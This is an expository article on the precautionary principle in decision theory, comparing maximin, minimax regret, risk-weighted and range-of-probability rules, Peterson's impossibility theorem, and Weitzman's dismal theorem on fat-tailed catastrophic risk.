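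The burden of proof also affects how much people learn about a product's risks. Requiring a company to demonstrate safety before it sells a product gives it a reason to pay for studies, whereas letting it sell until somebody proves harm gives it a reason not to look too closely. The Internet Encyclopedia describes Alessandra Arcuri's argument for dividing the burden. Opponents would have to produce some evidence of serious or irreversible harm, and proponents would have to supply information about the activity before getting approval.

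### Maximin

Maximin is the usual candidate for a formal rule when the probabilities are missing. The rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the worked example, the worst outcome is 0 for building and 100 for not building, so a decision-maker who follows maximin does not build.

To use maximin, a decision-maker only has to know the possible outcomes and rank them from best to worst, without knowing their probabilities or how much better one is than another. This is an advantage when experts cannot agree on those things. But followers of maximin also disregard this information when they have it, so they refuse to build even if the chance of disaster is known to be one in a billion and success is worth a million instead of 110.

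An example in the Internet Encyclopedia shows why maximin is hard to accept as a general rule. One option yields 7 in the first scenario and 6 in the second, while another yields 15 and 5. Maximin favours the first option because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5, even though the other option is far better in the first scenario and only slightly worse in the second. If the first scenario had a probability of 99%, choosing by maximin would be absurd.

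Hansson (1997), in *The Limits of Precaution*, accepts maximin as a formal version of the principle and lists its limits. A decision-maker must apply it to every option, including inaction. If not building carries its own small chance of a disaster worth 0, both options have the same worst outcome and maximin favours neither. Critics who say that precaution leads to paralysis rely on cases like this. The decision-maker must also exclude far-fetched scenarios, and Hansson finds it difficult to do so in a principled way. The result also depends on whether choices are assessed separately or together, because choices that are cautious individually can be reckless in combination. A doctor who gives antibiotics to every surgical patient is being careful with each of them, but if all doctors do so, they may breed resistant bacteria.

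### Minimax regret

Another rule, minimax regret, takes account of what people give up by being careful. The regret of an outcome is how much more a person could have got by choosing differently, given how the world turned out. The rule picks the option with the smallest maximum regret. In the table, regrets are in brackets.

| | If the technology is safe | If it is disastrous | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
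|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 110 (0) | 0 (100) | 0 | 100 |
| Do not build | 100 (10) | 100 (0) | 100 | 10 |

Minimax regret also favours not building, because refusing a safe technology means missing a gain of 10, while building a disastrous one means losing 100. The two rules disagree when success is worth more than 200, because the possible gain then exceeds the possible loss. If success is worth 250, for example, refusing a safe technology means a regret of 150, so minimax regret favours building, while maximin still favours not building.

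When there are two options and two possible states of the world, as here, minimax regret always gives the same answer as expected utility with a 50% chance of disaster, so a decision-maker who uses it may make this strange assumption without realizing it. If success is worth 110, the rule forbids building even when the risk of disaster is known to be one in a billion, and if success is worth 250, it recommends building even when the risk is known to be 90%.

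Adding an option that nobody should take can also change which option minimax regret selects. Suppose success is again worth 110, and a reckless version of the project would be worth 250 if the technology is safe and −200 if it is not. The largest regrets are now 140 for ordinary building, 150 for not building and 300 for the reckless version. The rule now selects ordinary building, although neither original option has changed.

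Supporters of precaution disagree about which rule fits their principle. In Hansson's example, a lake seems to be dying and adding iron acetate might save it. On one theory the chemical saves the lake, on another the lake recovers by itself, and on a third it dies anyway. The lake's death has a value of −12, and the chemical's harm to land animals that drink the water has a value of −5. The worst result is −17 for adding the chemical and −12 for doing nothing, so maximin favours doing nothing. But the largest regret is 5 for adding it and 7 for doing nothing, so minimax regret favours the chemical. Hansson thinks that taking precautions means avoiding the worst case, so he accepts maximin's answer. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to benefits that people would forgo. Steel concludes that the precautionary principle cannot be the same as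 both rules, because they contradict each other.

### Giving extra weight to bad outcomes

Buchak proposes a rule that is cautious without considering only the worst case. She adjusts the probability of success to reflect a person's attitude to risk, usually squaring it in her examples of a cautious person. If p is the probability of disaster, building is then worth (1 − p)² × 110 instead of (1 − p) × 110. This equals 100, the value of not building, when p is about 4.7%, so a cautious person would refuse to build above roughly half the ordinary break-even risk.

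| Rule | Refuse if success is worth 110 | Refuse if success is worth 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | At any risk above zero | At any risk above zero |
| Minimax regret | At any risk above zero | At no risk short of certainty |
| Buchak's rule, using the square | Above 4.7% | Above 36.8% |
| Expected utility | Above 9.1% | Above 60% |

Buchak thinks many attitudes to risk are reasonable. When a policy affects people whose attitudes are unknown, such as future generations, she would use the most cautious reasonable attitude. Unlike maximin and minimax regret, her rule needs probabilities, so disagreement among experts is still a problem.

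### Gardiner's conditions for using maximin

Stephen Gardiner's *A core precautionary principle* (2006) keeps maximin but restricts it to cases in which it seems reasonable. He takes the idea from John Rawls, who used maximin in a thought experiment about people choosing the principles of a just society without knowing their own place in it. In the Internet Encyclopedia's account, Gardiner's conditions are these:

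1. Nobody can know how likely the outcomes are, or any such knowledge is extremely insecure.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little for gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

A homeowner who buys insurance takes an everyday precaution, paying a modest premium to rule out ruin. A technology with enormous possible gains, such as artificial intelligence far more capable than people, is a harder case.

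Estimates of the chance of disaster that range from 0.1% to 20% are insecure, so they meet the Encyclopedia's condition about likelihoods. They would not meet Steel's version, which requires that nothing be known about the probabilities. Dominic Roser, who thinks that policy-makers almost always have some usable probability, would presumably say that this condition rarely holds. But the case for caution may not depend on this condition. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that a better basis for precaution is to pay more attention to bad outcomes even when their probabilities are known.

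An existential catastrophe is clearly an unacceptable outcome. But the case for refusing to build the technology also requires that refusing guarantee an acceptable minimum. A world without the technology would still have nuclear arsenals and natural pandemics. If one of these could cause an equally bad disaster that the technology might have prevented, refusing to build does not guarantee that minimum.

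The philosopher Jeroen Hopster writes that everyone working on the precautionary principle seems to agree that the disaster must be realistic, though they disagree about the rest. Whether it is realistic depends on the technology and on what people know at the time. Atmospheric ignition was a realistic worry briefly in 1942, until Hans Bethe did the calculation. Resnik would judge plausibility by criteria such as coherence, precedent and explanatory power, and he allows that a plausible threat may still be extremely improbable. Catastrophe from advanced AI has no precedent, so the case for taking it seriously rests mostly on argument. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* treats it as serious enough to justify regulation without conclusive evidence, but people who find the argument far-fetched will say that Gardiner's principle does not apply.

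The condition about gains causes the most disagreement. A comfortable person may care little about improvements, but someone with a fatal illness that the technology might cure will care a great deal, and so will people in severe poverty. Rawls's imaginary choosers share the same position, but governments have to choose for all of these people at once. The larger a technology's potential benefits, the harder it is to say that nobody should mind forgoing them.

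Defenders of the principle can reply that even a very large gain is small beside extinction, but people can still care about a gain that is small by comparison. If the point is only that the loss would be much bigger than the gain, the sensible choice also depends on how likely each is, and Gardiner's principle is meant for cases in which nobody knows. Jonathan Aldred gives a stronger reply, that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can make up for the risk of them. This view would satisfy the condition, but few people act on it, since almost everyone accepts some small risk of death for ordinary benefits.

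Steel objects that the conditions make the decision too easy. When people have little to gain and everything to lose, other rules often agree with maximin, so its good results in these cases are weak evidence for using it elsewhere. Minimax regret also favours not building when success is worth 110. The two rules disagree when success is worth 250, and Gardiner's principle gives no guidance on which to follow, because people would be giving up more than a little by not building.

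*The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) makes a related objection to Henry Shue, who uses Rawls's reasoning to defend ambitious cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. Rawls could stipulate a single chooser and two well-defined options, but climate policy has neither, and the precautions may themselves be costly or dangerous. The same is true of many technologies. "Not building" might mean a worldwide ban, a few years' pause or one company's decision to stop. A country that bans the technology at home does not secure the outcome worth 100 if another country builds it.

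## Can precaution be made coherent?

A government that bans a risky technology still faces whatever dangers exist without it. Critics of precautionary principles rely heavily on this point. Some argue that a strict principle forbids every option, including the precaution itself. Others argue that even a carefully worded version conflicts with basic requirements of rational choice. Defenders have answered many of these objections by narrowing the principle or attaching conditions to it, which leaves officials to judge whether the conditions hold.

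### When every option carries risk

In the best-known objection, *Laws of Fear* (2005), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, argues that strong versions of the precautionary principle are paralysing. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. A regulator that holds back a new medicine protects patients from its side effects, but other patients may die for lack of it. If a possible harm is enough to forbid an action, the principle forbids both nuclear power and coal, and both releasing the medicine and withholding it.

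Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. According to Buchak, he also attributes this to people focusing on the size of a harm and neglecting its probability. Buchak agrees that people are bad at estimating probabilities, but she thinks a person can reasonably give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would justify. Her view supports a cautious attitude, but not a principle that forbids everything.

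Daniel Steel answers the paralysis objection by requiring consistency, meaning that the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also count against it. Suppose a government closes its nuclear reactors under the catastrophe version, which restricts any activity that could plausibly cause a catastrophe. Replacing them with coal plants would probably fail the test, because burning coal contributes to climate change. Replacing them with wind farms would probably pass, since nobody has described a plausible way for wind farms to cause a catastrophe. Steel also requires efficiency, which favours the less costly of two precautions that both pass. Consistency and efficiency together make up what he calls proportionality.

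Consistency works well when one option is clearly safer, but it helps less when doing without a technology is also dangerous. In the earlier example, not building left a 5% chance of another disaster that building could have prevented. If both disasters are plausible and equally bad, the catastrophe version may count against both options. An official could avoid this result by distinguishing between causing a disaster and failing to prevent one, but that is a moral distinction, and people who would die in the disaster the technology could have prevented might not accept it. The official could also look for a third option, such as building the technology more slowly or with better protection.

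### Catastrophes that are merely possible

Neil Manson objects to versions of the precautionary principle that apply to any conceivable catastrophe. If the mere possibility of catastrophe is a reason to ban an activity, he argues, then the mere possibility that the ban will lead to catastrophe is a reason not to ban it. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, compare this objection to a standard reply to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because unbelief might lead to eternal suffering. Critics answered that, for all anyone knows, God might reward people who follow the evidence and punish those who believe out of fear.

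Nobody can rule out that growing genetically modified crops will end in disaster, or that banning them will, through some chain of shortages and wars. This defeats Steel's harsher sample version of the precautionary principle, under which a mere possibility of irreversible harm is enough for a ban, because the same rule would also prohibit the ban. It does not affect versions that require some evidence, because the evidence for one danger is often much better than the evidence for the other.

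Turner and Hartzell point out that raising the evidence requirement creates a different problem. People want the principle for cases in which the science is incomplete, but it would not cover those cases if it applied only after scientists had established how likely and how serious the harm is. The standard has to exclude invented dangers without also excluding poorly understood ones.

### How plausible must a danger be?

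Many defenders therefore combine precaution with a *de minimis* rule, under which decision-makers ignore sufficiently improbable dangers. The name comes from a legal maxim that courts should not concern themselves with trifles. Carter and Peterson write in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle* that the US Food and Drug Administration introduced the idea to risk regulation in the 1980s, because many substances can in principle cause cancer but are very unlikely to do so in the amounts people use. One of their examples is a food additive with a lifetime cancer risk of one in 19 billion.

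A threshold for the estimated risk is not enough, because the estimate may be unreliable. Suppose scientists put the chance that a substance causes cancer at one in a billion, but are only 1% confident in that figure. Multiplying the two numbers gives one in 100 billion, so the substance would seem safer the less the scientists trusted their own work. Carter and Peterson rightly reject this result. They also see a problem with setting two separate thresholds, one for the risk and one for confidence in the estimate. The risk from a substance that barely met both would count as negligible, while a far lower estimated risk would not if confidence in the estimate fell just below its threshold.

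The formula that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg used for collider safety removes much of this difficulty. Multiplying a risk estimate by the confidence in it leaves out the risk if the estimate is wrong. The formula adds that risk, weighted by the chance that the estimate is wrong. If the estimate is one in a billion, but the risk is one in a million if the estimate is wrong, the total is about one in a million when confidence in the estimate is very low and about one in 91 million when it is 99%. Doubt can also reduce the total. If scientists are only 1% confident in a model that gives a 10% chance of disaster, and would otherwise put the chance at one in a million, the total is about 0.1%. Doubt moves the estimate towards what people would believe without the model, so it can favour either more precaution or less.

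Many people would accept weaker evidence for action when the possible harm is greater. Carter and Peterson ask who decides how great the harm is. An environmental agency may regard the loss of an Alaskan salmon species as severe, while a construction company may not. In 2012, work on a $15 million highway project in Texas stopped for several weeks after a spider thought to be extinct turned up on the site. If the most worried party sets the standard, almost any activity could face restrictions. This is less of a problem for disasters that would kill everyone, since most people would call them severe, although people may still disagree about how much worse such disasters are than others.

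A fixed threshold can also let through risks that matter. Suppose a regulator ignores any chance of disaster below one in a million and approves a thousand projects, each with a chance of one in two million. The total chance of disaster is then about 0.05%. If a disaster is worth minus 100 million, as in an earlier example, the break-even risk is about one in ten million, so maximizing expected utility would mean rejecting all of these projects. But removing the threshold would leave the principle open to Pascal's mugging.

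### Peterson's impossibility theorem

In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006), Martin Peterson argues that precaution conflicts with other conditions that a rational person should accept. Thomas Boyer-Kassem's *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* concentrates on the more powerful of his two theorems, which shows that these four conditions cannot all hold:

1. If two options could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, and one is sufficiently more likely to do so, people should prefer the other, unless the fatal outcomes are negligibly unlikely.
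2. If a good outcome becomes more likely at the expense of a better one, some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for the loss.
3. If one option turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, people should not prefer the other.
4. People can compare all the options and rank them without going in a circle.

An example illustrates the second condition, which Peterson calls Archimedean. A gamble offers equal chances of gaining 10, gaining 5, losing 5 and losing 10. Moving ten percentage points of probability from the gain of 10 to the gain of 5 makes the gamble worse, and moving ten points from the loss of 10 to the loss of 5 exactly offsets this. Peterson finds the last three conditions reasonable, so he gives up the first and concludes that precaution cannot serve as a rule for choosing actions, though he allows that it might still guide beliefs.

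Boyer-Kassem objects that the theorem requires people to know all the possible outcomes, which they do not in cases of ignorance. For example, the damage chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer came as a surprise. He also thinks the Archimedean condition begs the question. Peterson himself describes the idea behind precaution as avoiding some outcomes even when the potential benefit of risking them is enormous. Anyone who holds this view already denies that ordinary gains can make up for a greater chance of a fatal outcome, so the two conditions unsurprisingly conflict.

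Boyer-Kassem's remaining objection is that Peterson's version of precaution considers only the most likely fatal outcome of each option. Suppose a nuclear plant is leaking and a repair team can try either of two methods. With numbers added to his example, the first method kills the team in any of seven situations, each with a probability of 5%, and the second kills it in one situation with a probability of 20%. Peterson's condition compares 5% with 20% and favours the first method, even though it has a 35% chance of killing the team. If an analyst describes the seven situations as one, the condition favours the second method. A sensible principle would add up the probabilities of all the ways an option could end in disaster, so its advice would not depend on how an analyst described them.

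Steel questions the word "exactly" in the Archimedean condition. When people can describe likelihoods only in words such as "unlikely", he thinks any claim that a change in one precisely balances a change in another would be arbitrary. Boyer-Kassem suggests that Peterson could answer by imagining a better-informed person with finer estimates. Steel's objection would then hold only where such estimates make no sense even in theory. Boyer-Kassem thinks this may be true in some cases, but not in many of the interesting ones.

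### Deep uncertainty and values that people cannot compare

Defenders of precaution often say that it is meant for cases of deep uncertainty, where people cannot rank some possibilities by likelihood, and cases where they cannot compare the values at stake. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2024) shows that versions of Peterson's results still hold in both kinds of case. The paper assumes only that people can identify at least one acceptable option in a set, not that they can rank all their options.

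Stewart's first result concerns catastrophes of different sizes. Suppose option A has a 9% chance of killing a million people and a 1% chance of killing a billion, while option B has a 1% chance of killing a million and a 9% chance of killing a billion. Both have a 10% chance of catastrophe. Under one version of precaution, two options that are equally likely to end in catastrophe must both be acceptable. But B is clearly worse, and it is ruled out by a separate condition that people should make worse outcomes less likely when all else is equal. Stewart acknowledges that defenders might drop the requirement to treat the two options alike. They would lose little by doing so, since people who fear catastrophe have good reason to care about its size.

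The second result is harder to avoid. It combines a version of Peterson's first condition with the assumption that the condition has at least one exception. In such an exception, two options have the same possible outcomes, only one of which is catastrophic, and the option that is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe is still acceptable. Suppose a fast programme of research on a dangerous virus makes both a vaccine and a deadly accident more likely than a slow programme does. A person who cannot decide whether the vaccine is worth the extra danger may regard both programmes as acceptable. That judgement violates the precautionary condition, even if the person never claims that lives saved and lives lost can be measured on one scale.

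One assumption forbids all such exceptions and the other asserts that there is one, so the proof is very short and reveals no hidden contradiction within precaution. It does show that under a strict precautionary rule, no benefit can ever justify a substantial increase in the chance of catastrophe. Stewart also holds that precaution needs some list of outcomes. The list may be vague and open to revision, but he doubts that the principle has interesting uses without one.

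### Between expected utility and maximin

Several rules lie between the extremes of maximin and expected utility. One is Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, which was among the rules compared in the worked example. It starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds the gain in utility from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least as well as the better one. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might use r(p) = p².

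Buchak illustrates this with a job at a start-up company. The job has a utility of 1 if the company fails, 4 if it does moderately well, 6 if it does very well and 7 if it is an amazing success. The chance of getting at least 4 is 80%, of at least 6 is 30%, and of 7 is 1%. Ordinary expected utility is therefore

1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01.

Squaring the three probabilities gives

1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 = 3.10.

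Someone with a secure job worth 3.5 should move to the start-up if they maximize expected utility, but stay if they follow the cautious rule. The cautious rule still gives every outcome some weight, so a large enough prize could justify the move.

In the worked example, squaring lowered the break-even risk from about 9.1% to about 4.7%. Buchak thinks the most cautious reasonable person might give the worse half of the possibilities about five times as much weight as the better half, though she stresses that this figure is speculative. It corresponds roughly to r(p) = p^2.5, which gives a break-even risk of about 3.7%. The table shows how the break-even risk changes when the disaster is worse.

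| Value of disaster | Expected utility | r(p) = p² | r(p) = p^2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 4.7% | 3.7% |
| −1,000 | 0.90% | 0.45% | 0.36% |
| −1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0005% | 0.0004% |

This kind of caution divides the break-even risk by about two or two and a half, however bad the disaster is, while a disagreement about how bad it is can change that risk by a factor of thousands. Agreeing on the size of the loss therefore does much more to settle the decision than adopting a more cautious attitude.

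### Rules for a range of probabilities

Buchak's rule requires a probability, but the experts' estimates in the worked example range from 0.1% to 20%. She leaves open what a group should do when its members disagree about probabilities, though she notes that they may still agree on a choice. For example, if every expert put the risk above 4.7%, a person who squares probabilities would refuse to build, no matter which expert was right.

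Other rules use the whole range of probabilities. Building has an expected utility of 88 at a 20% risk and about 109.9 at a 0.1% risk, while not building is worth 100 either way. A cautious decision-maker can judge each option by its lowest expected utility, a rule that decision theorists call Γ-maximin ("gamma-maximin"). Since 88 is less than 100, this rule favours not building. Stewart explains that it gives the same answer as expected utility when the range shrinks to a single probability, and the same answer as maximin when people know nothing about the probabilities.

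The Hurwicz rule takes a weighted average of the worst and best figures. If the worst figure has weight w, building is worth 88w + 109.9(1 − w), which exceeds 100 only when w is below about 45%.

| Weight on the worst estimate | Value of building | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 109.9 | Build |
| 40% | 101.1 | Build |
| 50% | 98.9 | Do not build |
| 100% | 88 | Do not build |

With only two outcomes, choosing a weight is equivalent to choosing a single probability. A weight of 50% is the same as using the midpoint of the range, about 10%. Choosing the weight therefore raises the same problem as deciding how to average the experts.

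Both rules also depend on who counts as an expert. Adding one expert who puts the risk at 30% reduces the lowest value of building to 77, and the mixed rule then favours building only if the worst estimate gets less than about 30% of the weight. If the panel excludes everyone whose estimate is above 9%, even the cautious rule favours building. Choosing the experts is another way of setting a plausibility threshold, and someone who wants a particular answer can try to change who is on the panel.

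Stewart prefers to apply trade-offs first and caution second. A decision-maker discards any option that is not best under at least one of the estimates still under consideration, then applies Γ-maximin to the rest. Building is best if the risk is 0.1% and not building is best if it is 20%, so both options pass the first step, and the second step selects not building. Paul Bartha and his colleagues reverse the order, first avoiding catastrophe and then maximizing expected utility among the remaining options. Their approach will appeal more to people who think avoiding catastrophe has absolute priority, and Stewart's to those who want every acceptable option to be best on some credible estimate.

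### Choosing for people whose attitudes are unknown

People can decide how much caution to apply when they gamble with their own lives, but governments choose for others, including some not yet born. When nobody knows those people's attitudes to risk, Buchak would assume the most cautious reasonable one. She defends this with the example of a driver who finds that the rear seat belts in a shared car do not work. The driver needs the passengers' permission to set off without the belts, but not to repair them and arrive late, even if everyone would have preferred to take the risk. Choosing ice cream for a friend is different because neither chocolate nor vanilla is the default, so even a slight hint of the friend's preference is enough to decide.

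She applies this to an invented choice about climate policy. An industrious policy has a 5% chance of severe warming, and a precautionary policy has a 1% chance. Severe warming has a utility of −10,000 for people in the future. If there is no noticeable warming, their utility is 500 under the industrious policy and 0 under the precautionary policy.

| Rule for future people | Industrious policy | Precautionary policy |
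|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | −25 | −100 |
| r(p) = p² | −524 | −199 |

In Buchak's example, expected utility favours the industrious policy, and the squared rule favours the precautionary one. Present people lose much less from severe warming than future people do, and would prefer the industrious policy under expected utility. Buchak argues that future people's preferences should prevail because they have more at stake and are at least as numerous. She also denies that present people can simply impose their own attitudes, since future people never authorized them to decide and may not resemble them.

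A bold person could resent losing a large gain because somebody else was careful. Buchak admits she cannot explain why this complaint should count for less than that of someone who suffers a disaster, and she relies on ordinary practice. The seat-belt case supports her, but waiting for the repair only makes the passenger late. A patient who dies because a government delayed a cure has a much stronger complaint.

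Her argument also fits some technologies better than others. She does not resolve the case where a policy may be wonderful for present people but terrible for future people, and a very powerful new technology could pose a similar problem. If the technology might instead protect future people from other disasters, the same caution applies to the dangers of going without it. Extinction is a further difficulty because it would leave no future people to complain about the risk. A defender of her argument would need to count the loss of those future lives in some other way, and people who hold person-affecting views may refuse to do so.

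### Sunstein's narrower principles

After arguing that the strong form of precaution was paralysing, Sunstein proposed two narrower principles in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). Under one of these, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, people who are still learning about a potential loss they could not undo should be willing to pay something extra to avoid it, because doing so keeps their options open. The extra payment has a limit, and other considerations still count.

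Irreversibility alone is too broad a condition for taking precautions. Every death is irreversible, and so is the demolition of any old building. Precautions can be irreversible too, since money spent on a sea wall or a power station is hard to recover. Officials therefore have to judge which permanent losses are serious, and compare those they risk with and without the precaution.

In its mildest form, the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle requires officials to take account of the expected harm from very unlikely disasters, including the wider social damage that may follow the initial deaths. In the worked example, this amounts to expected utility, with a break-even risk of 9.1% or lower once the wider damage counts. A stricter form adds a margin of safety, much as people pay more for insurance than they expect to get back. In the strictest cases, when nobody can assign probabilities,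 officials may try to eliminate the worst outcome if the cost is not too high. Sunstein requires officials to consider the dangers of the precaution itself in every case. This avoids paralysis, but his principles are also much closer to cost-benefit analysis than the Wingspread statement was.

### What the workable versions leave to judgement

The objections defeat any principle that would ban an activity merely because it could cause harm. They leave the Rio version intact, but it only removes one excuse for delay and is rarely enough to choose between options. The catastrophe version can guide action if it includes a plausibility threshold and Steel's consistency requirement, and if the precaution does not threaten a comparable catastrophe. The formal rules can guide action in more cases, as long as people can supply the numbers.

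Turner and Hartzell are more pessimistic and suspect that no version can become precise without becoming implausible. They point out that the Wingspread statement requires precautionary measures without specifying who must take them or pay for them. It also covers both health and the environment, and these can conflict, for example if a modified crop could feed hungry people but harm wildlife. If it required "the most effective" measures, people could choose them only if they understood what causes the harm, but the principle is meant for cases in which they don't.

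"Precaution" covers several kinds of action. A laboratory planning a dangerous experiment could cancel it, improve its containment, stockpile treatments or set aside money for victims. All four may be reasonable precautions against an accident that would kill a limited number of people. But compensation is useless if a disaster leaves nobody to receive it, and treatments may not exist for a new virus, so a principle for existential catastrophes has to rely mainly on cancellation and containment.

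Turner and Hartzell's complaint is strongest against principles in words. The formal rules are precise, but only because somebody has already chosen the numbers:

| Approach | Result in the worked example | What people must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe version, with Steel's consistency | Restrict building, if disaster is plausible and not building is safe enough | Which dangers are plausible, on both sides |
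| Buchak's rule, using the square | Build only if the risk is below 4.7% | A single probability, and how cautious to be |
| Γ-maximin | Do not build | Whose estimates are credible |
| Hurwicz rule | Build only if the worst estimate gets less than 45% of the weight | Whose estimates are credible, and the weight |

All four approaches are coherent enough to use, and none of them forbids every option. They can still lead to different decisions about the same technology, and officials who use the same rule can disagree too. For example, two officials who apply the Hurwicz rule with the same utilities and rely on the same experts can reach opposite decisions if one gives the worst estimate 40% of the weight and the other gives it 50%.

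## What follows if the worst case has no limit?

In the worked example, disaster always had a fixed value, such as 0 or minus a million. For some technologies, nobody can give an upper limit for the loss. If the possible losses grow at least as fast as their probabilities shrink, expected utility may have no finite value, and a tiny chance of disaster can outweigh everything else in the calculation.

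### When an average does not exist

Suppose a technology has a one-in-ten chance of causing a loss of 10, a one-in-a-hundred chance of a loss of 100, and so on, so that a loss of 10^k has probability 10^(-k) for every whole number k from 1 up. These probabilities add up to one ninth, which leaves an eight-in-nine chance of no loss. The average loss is the sum of each loss multiplied by its probability. Each product is 1, so the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 and so on, which grows without limit. The average would be finite if the probabilities fell fast enough as the losses grew, for example if a loss of 10^k had probability 10^(-2k).

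| Largest loss counted | Average loss if the probability is 10^-k | Average loss if the probability is 10^-2k |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.111 |
| 1 million | 6 | 0.111111 |
| 10^100 | 100 | about 0.111111 |

Ignoring every loss above 1,000 hardly changes the average if the analyst uses the smaller probabilities. With the larger ones, the average depends on the largest loss the analyst includes, even though the chance of losing more than a million is only about one in nine million. This second distribution has a fat tail, which means that probability falls so slowly as outcomes become more extreme that the extreme outcomes can dominate the average.

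Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, gives the example of a building code. Engineers who plan for earthquakes that strike about once a century might keep houses 100 metres away from a fault. They repeat the analysis with rarer and stronger earthquakes. Usually the safe distance changes little or soon settles. In the extreme case, which Nordhaus calls strong tail dominance, it keeps rising to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres, and no distance is best.

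If disaster in the worked example could bring a loss of 10^k with probability 10^-k for every positive whole number k, building would have an expected utility of minus infinity at any probability of disaster above zero. Maximizing expected utility would then rule out building, as maximin does, unless not building carried the same kind of danger.

### The dismal theorem

Fat tails may be hard to avoid when people have little experience of extreme events. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, derives them from ordinary statistics in a result he calls the dismal theorem. He compares consumption today with consumption about two centuries from now, after subtracting the damage from climate change. The same mathematics applies to any danger that could reduce consumption almost to zero.

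The first step is to show that uncertainty about the spread of possible outcomes makes extremely bad ones more likely. If people knew that the logarithm of future consumption followed a normal distribution, or bell curve, and knew its spread, they could treat very bad outcomes as extremely unlikely. But they have to estimate the spread from limited data, and the true spread may be larger than their estimate. Averaging over all the possible spreads gives a Student-t distribution, which looks much like the bell curve in the middle but has fat tails. On the bell curve, the chance of a result at least six standard deviations below the average is about one in a billion. On a Student-t distribution with ten degrees of freedom, roughly what eleven observations would support, the chance of a result at least six units below the centre is about one in 15,000.

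Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, shows how much the shape of the tail can matter. He fits a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed curve to the same two estimates of how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled.

| Warming of at least | Fat tail | Thin tail |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 50% | 50% |
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
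| 10°C | 1.4% | 0.00007% |
| 12°C | 0.8% | 0.00000003% |

The curves agree at the two points used to fit them but differ by a factor of 20,000 at 10°C, where nobody has any observations.

The second step concerns marginal utility, the value of one extra unit of consumption. In Weitzman's model, it equals C^-η, where C is consumption and η measures how averse people are to risk. He suggests 2 as a plausible value of η. An extra unit is then worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to someone left with 1% of today's consumption. As consumption approaches zero, marginal utility rises without limit.

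The third step compares how fast marginal utility grows with how fast the probability shrinks as outcomes get worse. Let y be the fall in the logarithm of consumption. With η at 2, marginal utility grows like e^(2y), while the probability shrinks only like 1/y^m, where m increases with the amount of data and prior knowledge. If m is 11, going from y = 10 to y = 20 makes the outcome about 2,000 times less likely but makes an extra unit of consumption about 500 million times more valuable. With more data, the probability shrinks faster and the growth in marginal utility takes longer to outweigh it, but for any finite amount of data it eventually does, so expected marginal utility is infinite. People today should therefore be willing to give up an unlimited amount, per unit, to guarantee a little more consumption in the future.

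This result depends on levels of consumption at which nobody could live. When y is 10, consumption is about 1/22,000 of today's level. Weitzman therefore adds a minimum level of consumption.

### Putting a cap on the loss

Economists estimate the "value of a statistical life" from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. The usual figure is very roughly 100 times a person's annual consumption. Weitzman uses a similar number, λ, for civilization as a whole. It sets the level of consumption below which everyone dies and makes the loss from their deaths finite. He thinks λ should be much larger than 100 but knows of no reliable way to estimate it.

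When η is 2, the share of consumption worth giving up to remove a probability q of such a disaster is qλ/(1 + qλ). Weitzman works out one case, in which λ is 1,000 and q is 0.5%, and gets 83%. The other figures in the table come from the same formula.

| Value of λ | Share worth paying to remove a 0.5% risk | Share worth paying to remove a one-in-a-million risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 0.01% |
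| 1,000 | 83% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 1% |
| 1 million | 99.98% | 50% |

The answers are now finite, but they depend heavily on a number nobody knows how to set. In *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, Frank (2017) doubts that how people treat risks to themselves is a legitimate basis for valuing civilization. He also asks whether civilization is worth only the sum of the lives in it.

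Frank describes an alternative by the economist Simon Dietz, who capped the loss directly by excluding any above 99% of consumption. In a scenario that stabilizes greenhouse gases, he estimated the average damage from a ton of carbon dioxide at about $378. A US government estimate using the same model was about $43, but it used a higher discount rate, so the two are not strictly comparable. When Dietz changed his assumptions about discounting and the curvature of utility, his figure fell to $224. Including catastrophes raised the estimate a great deal, but those assumptions still mattered, even though Weitzman had suggested the debate about discounting might be secondary.

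### Nordhaus's objections and Weitzman's reply

Nordhaus objects that the theorem requires very strong assumptions about both utility and probability. Suppose the world could deflect an asteroid for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, people should pay however unlikely the collision is, even if its probability is 10^-1,000,000. Nordhaus finds this unrealistic, because societies accept a tiny chance of total loss when preventing it would be ruinously expensive. He suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad.

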